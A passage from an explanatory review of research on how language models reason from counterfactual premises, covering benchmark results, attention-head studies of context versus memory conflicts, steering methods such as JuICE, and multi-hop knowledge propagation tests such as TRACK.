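The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3. Answering from memory, the models matched an accepted answer on 22–26% of the questions, and step-by-step reasoning raised this only to 24–27%. Adding Wikipedia passages found by keyword search to the prompt raised accuracy to 41–47%, so missing facts contributed to many of the original failures.

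Reasoning was still a problem for weaker systems. FiD, a smaller system the researchers trained on these questions, answered only 225 of 540 correctly (41.7%) even when its search had found the right passage. But the dataset has no matching questions without the "if" clause, so these scores don't measure how much difficulty the hypothetical added.

Some of the expected answers are also doubtful. The video game *Elmo's ABCs* came out in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001. In one question, the premise is that the North American release was at the same time as the European one, and the model must give the year of the European release. Yu and colleagues count "1999" as correct and attribute the answer "2001" to poor counterfactual reasoning. But the most natural reading of the premise moves the North American release to 2001 and leaves the European date unchanged.

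Another question is where LeBron James would have played in 2018–19 if he had not joined the Los Angeles Lakers. The expected answer is his previous team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, but he was a free agent and could have signed with another team. Only 11.2% of the questions have more than one accepted answer, so a model can lose points for a reasonable answer.

### Reasoning or word association

Using very familiar facts is one way to reduce the effect of missing knowledge. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models short texts such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with". They compared the probabilities the models gave to two endings, "cabbages" and "fish". In another condition, the second sentence began "In reality", which made "fish" the right ending.

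The table shows how often each model preferred endings like "cabbages" in a large set of automatically generated texts.

| Model | No premise | "Because cats are carnivores" | "If cats were vegetarians" | The same, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
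| MPNet | 36.6% | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |

RoBERTa and MPNet seem to have mostly associated "vegetarians" with "cabbages", because they still preferred "cabbages" when the text had returned to reality (last column). Judged only by the third column, they would have seemed to reason from the premise fairly well. Only GPT-3 changed its preference substantially, and it was less sensitive to the change on a smaller set taken from psychology experiments, where its figure fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

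A further experiment replaced "cats" with "pets", a word the models did not strongly associate with any particular food. After "If the pets were vegetarians", the text continued with what people "in fact" feed them. The "if" implies that the pets are not vegetarians, so "fish" is the better ending. On the large set, GPT-3 preferred endings like "fish" 47.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% after "Because the pets are vegetarians". The grammar had some effect, but the word "vegetarians" still strongly influenced which ending GPT-3 preferred.

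Li and colleagues also report that models overrode a fact more readily when they had learned it better. This is surprising if memory and the prompt simply compete. The researchers suggest that well-known facts appear more often in training data, and so also appear in more hypotheticals.

Jeripity Venkata later found that GPT-5.5 gave up its answers less often when the subject was popular, which suggests the opposite. In his experiment, however, a source claimed that the model's answer was wrong, whereas "if cats were vegetarians" makes no claim about real cats. A model could reasonably keep a familiar fact when a source disputes it and still set that fact aside for a hypothetical.

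### New facts in the prompt and in the weights

Two studies from 2025 report more favourable results for stating a new fact in the prompt, but they compare this with teaching the model the fact by fine-tuning and leaving it out of the prompt. Yamin and colleagues instead used fine-tuning to teach a model how to handle premises, and kept the premise itself in the prompt.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 invented news items with five multiple-choice questions each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as

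(x + y) · y

and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another announces that the programming library NumPy now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis". To predict what a piece of code will output, a model has to combine this with what it remembers about the library. Other questions need no memory. After reading that Andres Patel has become the fastest man over 100 metres, a model can name him by copying.

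The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. When the news was in the prompt, the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered accurately, while those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion did poorly. Even the larger models did poorly when fine-tuned on the news alone.

Fine-tuning worked better when the models wrote their own training data. With the news in its prompt, a model wrote questions and answered them. The researchers then trained it on these questions and answers with the news removed from the prompt. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt.

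If the training text also included the news before each question, the models learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues explain that a model could already predict the answer from the news, so training had little to correct. Fine-tuning also sometimes made a model worse at using the same news when it appeared in the prompt.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on made-up facts. One dataset, from earlier work, describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed *A Journey Through Time*. For some of them, the dataset always gave the name before the description, while the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. When it was instead fine-tuned on the dataset, its accuracy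 was near zero, because it always chose names it had learned to produce after a description.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for some other inferences. The researchers built a larger dataset around 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense ones. For some categories, the text gave only the parent category, so the model had to work out which properties the new category inherited. This resembles propagation, since one stated fact has many unstated consequences. On these questions, putting the text in the prompt improved accuracy very little over fine-tuning.

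Lampinen and colleagues invented their facts so that the model could not already know them, so it also had no old answers to override. Some of the news in Park and colleagues' study overturns well-known facts. In one item, for example, Patel replaces Usain Bolt as the fastest man. Most of the questions include a wrong answer that a model would probably choose without the news. But the researchers kept the news plausible, so a model could take it as a recent event or discovery, which is much harder with a premise such as Paris being in Italy. Both studies support putting a new fact in the prompt rather than in the weights, but neither shows how well a model handles a premise that it has good reason to think false.

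### Why the verdicts differ

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for tasks of different difficulty. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer code to separate two of them. In an intervention, the model works out what a program would do with a changed input. In what the paper calls a true counterfactual, the model must first use what actually happened to infer something hidden. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and an input of 3 gave 10. To work out what an input of 5 would have given, the model must first infer that the secret number is 7, then add it to 5 to get 12.

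Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, were nearly perfect on interventions in code but scored below 50% on true counterfactuals. The Eiffel Tower question is closer to an intervention, because the model has to remember the missing link rather than infer it from evidence. Poor scores on counterfactuals therefore don't imply that a model will get the Eiffel Tower question wrong.

Memory can also affect accuracy when a model doesn't need it. *MemoReason* (2026) compares performance on documents about real and fictitious facts, keeping the documents' structure and the logic of the questions the same, and finds lower performance on the fictitious versions. A model may therefore do worse when facts are altered even if it doesn't revert to the old answers, perhaps because familiar facts make a text easier to follow.

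Wang and colleagues' hypothetical questions provide related evidence on 2026 models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11 out of 100, second to GPT-5.5. The researchers found that 30.3% of Claude's weaker answers departed from the premise, about twice GPT-5.5's rate. All six models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on historical and social ones, whose consequences depend on less stable mechanisms. Because the questions require long written answers and the scores combine several abilities, these results can't show whether GPT-5 Thinking's near-chance result came from the model or from the wording of that test's questions.

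## How context and memory compete inside the network

A model that answers "France" to the Eiffel Tower question may have failed to connect the tower with Paris, or it may have made the connection but given the stored fact about France more weight than the premise. Researchers try to separate such causes by measuring the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt, or by altering them to see whether the answer changes. Most of these studies use small open models and questions about a single fact, so they cover only part of what the Eiffel Tower question requires.

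### Splitting a score into contributions

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and compared the scores for "Google" and "Apple" as the next word. With the premise about Paris, the prompt would be "Redefine: Paris is in Italy. Paris is in". A transformer would process it roughly as follows:

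1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks (the part of a layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately) add remembered associations to the list at "Paris", including France.
2. In later layers, attention brings information from "Paris" and "Italy" to the final position. Each layer has several attention heads, which choose separately where to read from and what to add.
3. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into scores for the possible next tokens. A higher score means a higher probability.

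Each block adds to the list instead of replacing it. If x^l is the list at the final position after layer l, then

x^l = x^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where a^l is what the attention heads add and m^l is what the feed-forward block adds. The final list is therefore a sum, and so is any score computed from it. Let D be the score for "Italy" minus the score for "France". Then

D = D(input) + Σ D(heads) + Σ D(feed-forward blocks)

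and "Italy" is e^D times as probable as "France". (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the list before the model computes the scores.) Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Component | Adds to "Italy" | Adds to "France" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that copies "Italy" from the premise | +2.5 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Head that retrieves the country stored for Paris | +0.3 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
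| Head that lowers the score of a copied word | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Feed-forward blocks | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.3 |

"Italy" is 1.35 times as probable as "France". Doubling the output of the third head would change D to −0.6 and make "France" the more probable answer, if the other components stayed the same. In a real network they often change, because later layers take the output of earlier ones as input.

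### Separate heads for memory and context

The studies of attention heads in this part and the next examine only single-fact recall, in which the prompt states a false fact and then asks for that same fact.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts that stated a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the country's capital. They calculated how much each attention head contributed to the difference between the scores of the true capital and the stated one. They called heads that consistently favoured the true capital "memory heads" and heads that consistently favoured the stated one "in-context heads".

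In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 reversed the head's effect. The share of answers giving the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2%, while the share giving the remembered city fell from 43% to 4%. It was harder to push the model the other way, as strengthening the same head raised the remembered city's share only to 50%.

The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, which suggests that it retrieved facts about places and was not a general switch between memory and context. A test on facts from other fields supports this, since the same change led the model to give fewer remembered answers but also fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that matched neither.

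Ortu and colleagues tested a wider range of facts on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. The false word scored higher than the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Attention contributed more to the gap between the two scores than the feed-forward blocks did, and the first five of the 12 layers contributed almost nothing.

Two of the network's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false word. Both read from that word's position and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of the true answer. In the Paris example, they would favor "France" mainly by lowering the score of "Italy". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

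The true answer also won more often when the two words were similar in meaning. For Pythia-6.9B, it won in almost 45% of the prompts with the most similar pairs. "Italy" and "France" are fairly similar words, so by this measure the Paris premise is one of the harder ones to follow.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of separate heads into a method called PH3. They estimated each head's causal effect on the remembered answer and on the prompt's answer. They then removed the heads that most hindered the prompt's answer to make a model rely on the prompt, or the heads that most hindered the remembered answer to make it rely on memory.

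Later studies gave this picture mixed support. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues but found much less specialisation among the heads of the newer Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that changing the strength of certain heads still affected the answers when the premises and sentence structures were different, but cautioned that strengthening heads to restore true answers may not work in general.

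### Heads that carry both

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested the same models with either a single false sentence, as in the earlier studies, or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. The paragraph influenced the models' answers much more strongly. *Memory vs. Context?*, a September 2026 paper, made a similar comparison on 31 models. Replacing a false sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

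Li and colleagues ranked the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false sentence's answer. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the prompt contained a paragraph. Removing one of them raised the false answer's probability by 13 points with the sentence prompt and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph prompt. The same head could support memory or context, depending on what it received from earlier layers. The researchers call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

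They show how it could arise with a simplified two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. Applied to the Paris prompt, the first head marks "Italy" as the word that followed an earlier mention of the fact. The second head can then read from "Italy" and copy it, or read from "Paris" and recall France. It copies "Italy" when

e^(C₁) × C₃ > e^(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ determine how much attention the second head pays to "Italy" and to "Paris". C₃ and C₄ determine how much the head raises the scores of the copied word and the remembered word. Training on both copying and recall can produce this kind of head, and the two conflict when one prompt requires both.

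This also explains why removing heads can backfire. Suppose both heads contributed to the answer "Italy" and someone removes them to get "France". If only the first head were removed, the second would read from "Paris" and recall France, but removing both prevents this. Something similar happened in Gemma when researchers ranked heads by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the remembered answer. Removing the top head raised it from 3% to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%.

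Their own method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), has two stages:

1. Select a few heads, such as five, whose adjustment moves the model towards the desired answer in every type of prompt tried, whether the conflict comes from a sentence, a paragraph or neither.
2. Run the prompt once and save those heads' outputs. Then run it again, adding a positive or negative multiple of each saved output to what the head produces the second time.

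In the two-layer example, the second run subtracts the outputs that the heads produced in the first run. This cancels the first head's contribution, so the second head now recalls France. The subtraction removes only the "Italy" that the second head produced in the first run.

The table shows how often two models gave the true answer, averaged over six sets of facts such as capitals, book authors and company founders.

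| Model | Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 2B | PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2B | JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 2B | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction to use memory | 82.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% |
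| Llama 2 7B | PH3 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

JuICE almost removed the effect of the false text. On Llama 2, PH3 did nearly as well when the false text was a single sentence, but much worse when it was a paragraph. The second run made a large difference, particularly for Gemma. JuICE needed only four examples to choose its heads, compared with 200 for PH3, although the researchers used further data to set the multipliers. Heads chosen using capital cities also worked for the other kinds of fact, unlike the geographical head that Yu and colleagues found.

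For a stipulated premise, getting the model to favor context over memory matters more than the reverse. On five datasets where the right answer came from the prompt, JuICE raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% for Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% for Llama 2. Context-aware decoding reached 51.1% for Gemma and 41.4% for Llama 2.

Li and colleagues tested the two directions on separate datasets, so their results don't show whether JuICE would help or harm answers to questions that require both sources, such as the Eiffel Tower question.

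*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, traces how information about particular entities passes between tokens. It used a probe that can detect any chosen entity in a network's internal lists of numbers. Remembered and contextual knowledge travelled through different sets of attention heads, and heads competed for attention only within each set. Traces of the conflicting knowledge remained across the layers when the sources disagreed. When they agreed, the shared information built up gradually, and the amount determined how much it influenced the answer.

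Finding different sets of heads does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the probe tracks which information moves between tokens, while their experiments measure how the answer changes when a head is removed. A head that carries only contextual information could still affect the remembered answer by changing the input to later layers.

If traces of both sources persist, the network can answer "Italy" without having erased France. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could identify from activations in the middle and upper layers whether a model was drawing on the prompt or on memory.

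### Resolving the bridge entity in time

To answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, the network has to find the bridge entity in one layer and use it in a later one. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how six open models from the LLaMA and Pythia families do this with facts learned in training. Its main example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

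They first removed questions that a model could answer by association. For example, they left out the question about "Imagine" if the model completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To look for Lennon inside the network, they took the list of numbers the model computed at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that led the model to name and describe whatever the list represented.

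The models named the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first became readable at layer 8 on average and the final answer at layer 17. Between those layers, attention carried information from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt.

This order suggests a reason for failure, because layers differ in the facts they can retrieve. If the network identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may be unable to retrieve his spouse's name, even though the model can give it when asked directly.

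The researchers tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall each of the two facts separately. They copied the list of numbers at one position from a later layer into an earlier one, then reran the layers that followed. This "back-patching" gives the network a second pass through its earlier layers, and it corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers. That range is an upper limit, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked.

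The layer averages support the explanation less consistently. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so late recognition can't be the only cause.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) also found that the second hop was weaker in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They found strong evidence that models internally recalled the bridge entity, but only moderate evidence that the models then used it. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

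In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to combine facts. The networks learned to do so only after training far past the point where they fitted the training data, and even then they failed on combinations unlike those in training. The paper suggested that letting layers share their knowledge might help. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer. Long training did not always give these networks the two-step pathway, and they still had trouble with new facts.

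### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, directly changed a bridge entity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge entity was Texas.

Researchers built a second, more interpretable network that imitates a language model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Dallas group in the original model, the Texas group weakened too, but the capital group hardly changed.

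Next, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and took the California features from it. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though some that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

This is close to what a premise such as "Dallas is in California" should cause. Once the bridge entity had changed, the rest of the network combined the new entity with a remembered fact that nobody had supplied. But the researchers made the change by hand, whereas with a premise in the prompt, the network has to make it itself. Dallas's stored link to Texas would compete with the premise at that step. The researchers' method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show what determines whether the network uses a word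 in the prompt or a stored association.

The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips the Texas step, alongside the two-step path. They describe their cases as selected successes, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What this predicts for a premise about the second hop

In the Eiffel Tower question, the first hop comes from memory and the premise replaces the second. If the network works as Biran and colleagues describe, it must first link the tower to Paris. Attention can then match that result with "Paris" in the premise and bring "Italy" to the final position. If Paris becomes available only after the layers that do this matching, the premise will have little effect, and the model will probably still answer "France".

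A question that combines a remembered fact with a second fact stipulated in the prompt should in one respect be easier than a question that needs two remembered facts. Later layers can read the second fact from the prompt even if they couldn't have retrieved it from memory. But if the prompt says that Paris is in Italy, "Italy" also has to outweigh the stored fact that Paris is in France.

A model may also link the Eiffel Tower directly to France, because many texts mention them together. Stipulating that Paris is in another country wouldn't affect this shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) argues that tests should exclude questions that models can answer through such associations. On ordinary questions, shortcuts make a model look more capable than it is, but under a counterfactual premise they lead to the old answer.

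These accounts make some predictions that researchers could test:

- A premise about Paris should change answers about Paris more often than answers about its monuments.
- Monuments that the network connects with Paris in later layers should keep their old country more often.
- Back-patching should correct some of the remaining errors.
- Monuments with a strong direct link to France should resist the premise even when the network identifies Paris early.

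Biran and colleagues did not test stipulated facts, because their prompts contained no premises. Yu, Ortu, Li and their colleagues did put false facts in the prompt, but asked only about the facts themselves. Yamin and colleagues showed that a small transformer can learn to apply premises about the second hop, but accuracy alone doesn't establish whether timing explains the failures of larger models.

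The same account may explain why written reasoning can help. Once a model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the word "Paris" is part of its input, and every layer can use it in producing the next token. The premise and memory then conflict over only a single fact. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better than back-patching when the only goal is correct answers. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee the right answer, since a model could still continue with "which is in France".

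More recent models can answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning. In tests described on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% right and Claude Opus 4 got 17%. Including the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini's score to 60% and Opus's to 31%. On three-hop questions, the filler raised Gemini's score from 18% to 34% and Opus's from 5% to 7%. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off, so the tester used a workaround and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong.

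Filler gives the network more positions to calculate in, but no more layers. If a shortage of layers were the only obstacle, filler shouldn't help this much. These questions also used remembered facts, so the scores don't measure how either model would handle stipulated facts.

### Counterfactual reasoning learned from number sequences

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, left stored facts out altogether. They trained small networks on sequences of number pairs, where each pair follows the rule

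y = βx + u

The multiplier β is the same throughout a sequence, while the hidden amount u differs from pair to pair. After reading the pairs, the network has to work out what y would have been in one of them if x had been different.

Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. Then u must be 1, and if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The network isn't told β or u. It has to estimate β from the other pairs and keep u as it was, which amounts to calculating

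new y = old y + β × (new x − old x)

A transformer with GPT-2's design learned to do this almost perfectly. Three older kinds of network also learned it, but needed more example pairs to reach a similar error. A version of the transformer without attention did no better than always guessing the average, however many pairs it was given. Versions with attention but no feed-forward blocks improved with more pairs. These results make sense because the calculation has to combine numbers from different positions.

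Networks that spread eight attention heads over multiple layers had lower error than a network with all eight in one layer. Training on more varied sequences also reduced the error, including on test sequences drawn from a different distribution.

The dependence on attention and depth fits the work on two-hop recall, but this task differs because the input contains everything the network needs and no remembered value of y contradicts the new one. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to work out the consequences of a changed value when memory doesn't interfere.

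## Several changed facts in longer chains of reasoning

When a country elects a new government, many facts change at once, and the answer to one question can depend on several of them. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TRACK to test cases like this. Its new facts are true, unlike counterfactual premises such as "Paris is in Italy."

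TRACK has 1,500 problems, 500 in each of three domains. The encyclopedic questions, such as where the British prime minister's spouse was born, require combining two to six facts taken from Wikidata in September 2025. The coding problems require functions from external libraries, which may have changed since a model's training. The mathematics problems come with worked solutions, and each necessary step counts as a fact.

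### From probing to scoring

The test has five steps:

1. Split a problem into the facts it requires, usually about four or five.
2. Ask the model about each fact separately, ten times. The fact counts as known if the right answer is the most frequent one.
3. Give the model the whole problem without help.
4. Give it the problem again, followed by the facts it didn't know and a request to update its knowledge with them.
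5. Score both replies.

The answer score records whether the final answer is right. For the faithfulness score, GPT-5-mini judges whether the reasoning implies every required fact, including those already part of the model's knowledge. The joint score counts a reply only if it passes both. Like the stricter measure proposed for MQuAKE, the joint score is meant to exclude right answers reached through wrong intermediate steps.

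A fact that is unknown to a model may not conflict with anything the model has learned. The probing prompt told models to guess if necessary, so a fact would count as unknown both for a model that gave ten different wrong names and for one that named a former prime minister ten times. Only the model that repeated the former prime minister's name clearly has an old answer to override.

### Large gains in one domain

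The table shows the joint score, in percent, without and with the missing facts. None of these models was in its separate thinking mode.

| Model | Encyclopedic: without | With | Code: without | With | Mathematics: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
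| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

Qwen-3 1.7B did better than GPT-4.1-mini on the encyclopedic questions when both received the missing facts, but it probably had an easier task. It lacked at least one fact for 498 of the 500 questions, compared with 363 for GPT-4.1-mini. A model that lacks more facts receives more of the chain in its prompt and has less to recall. GPT-4.1-mini had a joint score of 74.8% on the questions where it received facts, but the published figures imply a score of only about 60% on the rest, where it lacked none of the facts and received none.

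Llama-3.2 barely improved at any of the three sizes tested. This is surprising because Li and colleagues found that the older Llama 2 7B often followed a single false sentence in its prompt. Feng and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to use the facts faithfully, but their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler cause, such as a prompt format that worked poorly for Llama.

On code, GPT-4.1-mini already knew every required function in 381 of the 500 problems, so it received no new facts for them. On the other 119, its joint score rose from 34.5% to 39.5% with the missing facts supplied, but each figure had a margin of error of more than eight points. Over all 500 problems, 72.7% of its programs used every required function correctly, but only about half of those also gave the right result, so knowing the functions wasn't the main difficulty.

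In mathematics, the supplied facts can include intermediate results. In one example, the model must find the price of a pencil, and one of the facts gives that price in dollars, so the model only has to convert it to cents. GPT-4.1-mini's improvement may therefore come partly from being given parts of the solution.

### One missed fact in a chain

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the country where the British prime minister's spouse was born?" and the prompt supplies the fact that Keir Starmer is prime minister, as he was in September 2025. A model that misses this fact could reason as follows:

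| Step | Right answer | Model's answer | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Keir Starmer | Rishi Sunak | Direct |
| Spouse | Victoria Starmer | Akshata Murty | Propagated |
| Country of birth | United Kingdom | India | Propagated |
| Capital | London | New Delhi | Propagated |

The last three steps are accurate, but they are about the wrong person. Feng and colleagues count the first required fact missing from the reasoning as a direct failure and any later missing facts as propagated errors. Averaged over the models, direct failures made up 7.9–14.6% of all required facts, depending on the domain, and propagated errors made up 7.6–32.2%. In some direct failures, the model had given the missing fact correctly when asked about it separately.

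The labels depend only on the order of the errors, so a "propagated" error may be unrelated to the first. The errors do seem to cluster more than chance would explain. If a model missed each of four facts independently 20% of the time, about 15% of all facts would be direct failures and 5% would be later misses. The highest observed rate of later misses is six times that. But errors would also cluster if some replies left out most of their reasoning, or if some models failed on whole questions much more often than others.

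*Thinking to Recall* (2026) provides separate evidence that errors carry forward. It found that reasoning helped models recall answers to simple, single-step factual questions, partly because related facts in the reasoning led them to the right answer. But when a model invented an intermediate fact, its final answer was more likely to be invented too.

### Facts for many questions at once

Feng and colleagues also pooled the missing facts from 10, 100 or all 500 questions and gave the model the whole list with every question, so it had to pick out the few facts it needed. The table shows joint scores on the encyclopedic questions.

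| Model | 1 question's facts | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.6% | 59.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 77.7% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, thinking | 73.6% | 45.6% | 24.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.8% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The longest possible list would have about 2,000 facts and 25,000 tokens, so prompt length could explain part of the decline. It can't easily explain the first drop, because a list for ten questions has at most about 40 facts on average, or 500 tokens. The model may have more trouble choosing among similar sentences. The questions use only 34 kinds of relation, so a long list has many sentences of the form "X is married to Y". To find the right one, the model needs X, which is often a name it has just worked out.

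GPT-4.1-mini's score held steady, although its full list was probably shorter than Qwen-3 1.7B's because the model had fewer gaps. In mathematics, however, its joint score fell from 86.4% with one question's facts to 81.7% with the full list, only slightly above the 79.3% it scored with no facts. Scores on code changed little for all the models in the table.

MeLLo, which looks up stored facts one sub-question at a time, did better on encyclopedic questions as the number of stored facts grew. With Qwen-3 4B, its joint score rose from 7.9% to 26.6%, but the same model scored 58.8% when it read the full list of facts.

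Training can also help a model ignore irrelevant facts. In *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to acknowledge the new facts, decide which were relevant, apply those and reason to an answer. The model reached 90.2% on multi-hop questions, and heavy distraction lowered its accuracy by only 6.3%. But the training used MQuAKE's counterfactual cases with at most four irrelevant facts, far fewer than TRACK's longer lists contain.

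### Whether supplying facts can hurt

Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that giving a model updated facts can make it perform worse than giving it none. There is little evidence that this happens when the facts are simply added to the prompt. Across seven models and three domains, there are 21 comparisons between prompts with and without a question's missing facts. The joint score was lower with the facts in five of them, by at most 1.6 points, and every drop was within the margin of error.

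The joint score fell much further when Qwen-3 also used its thinking mode, in which it writes extra reasoning before its reply. These are the results for Qwen-3 1.7B in mathematics:

| Condition | Right answer | Faithful reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts, no thinking | 58.6% | 64.0% | 48.3% |
| Facts, no thinking | 57.6% | 66.8% | 49.2% |
| Facts and thinking | 75.6% | 19.3% | 7.1% |

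With thinking, the model got many more answers right, but its joint score fell sharply. The judging rules may explain the drop. The judge marks a required fact "neutral" if the reasoning it is shown doesn't mention or imply that fact, and one "neutral" fails the whole reply. A model that worked out the solution while thinking and then wrote a short reply could therefore fail, but Feng and colleagues don't specify whether the judge also saw the thinking text.

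The figures in the last row also imply that, with thinking, about 37% of replies with "faithful" reasoning had the right answer, compared with about 85% of the others. At least for this model, the faithfulness score seems to have penalised replies that left out steps. If it measured the quality of reasoning, one would expect the "faithful" replies to be right more often than the others.

This doesn't explain every loss. On encyclopedic questions with the missing facts supplied, thinking lowered Qwen-3 1.7B's answer score from 90.9% to 51.2% and Qwen-3 4B's from 94.1% to 63.4%, while Qwen-3 8B's rose slightly. The smaller models may have reached the limit of 8,192 output tokens, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. It also didn't test thinking without the supplied facts, so these scores can't show whether supplying the facts lowered performance.

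Some ways of using the facts clearly made answers worse. In mathematics, MeLLo lowered Qwen-3 8B's answer score from 85.0% to 65.3%, probably because a series of lookups is a poor way to solve an equation. Fine-tuning Qwen-3 4B on the missing facts for all 500 questions in a domain lowered its joint score to 0% on both encyclopedic questions and code.

The abstract also claims that performance gets worse as the number of facts increases. This was true of the Qwen models on encyclopedic questions, but they still usually scored higher with the full list than with no facts. With thinking mode off, Qwen-3 1.7B had a joint score of 22.2% with the full list and 4.5% with no facts.

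### Several counterfactual facts

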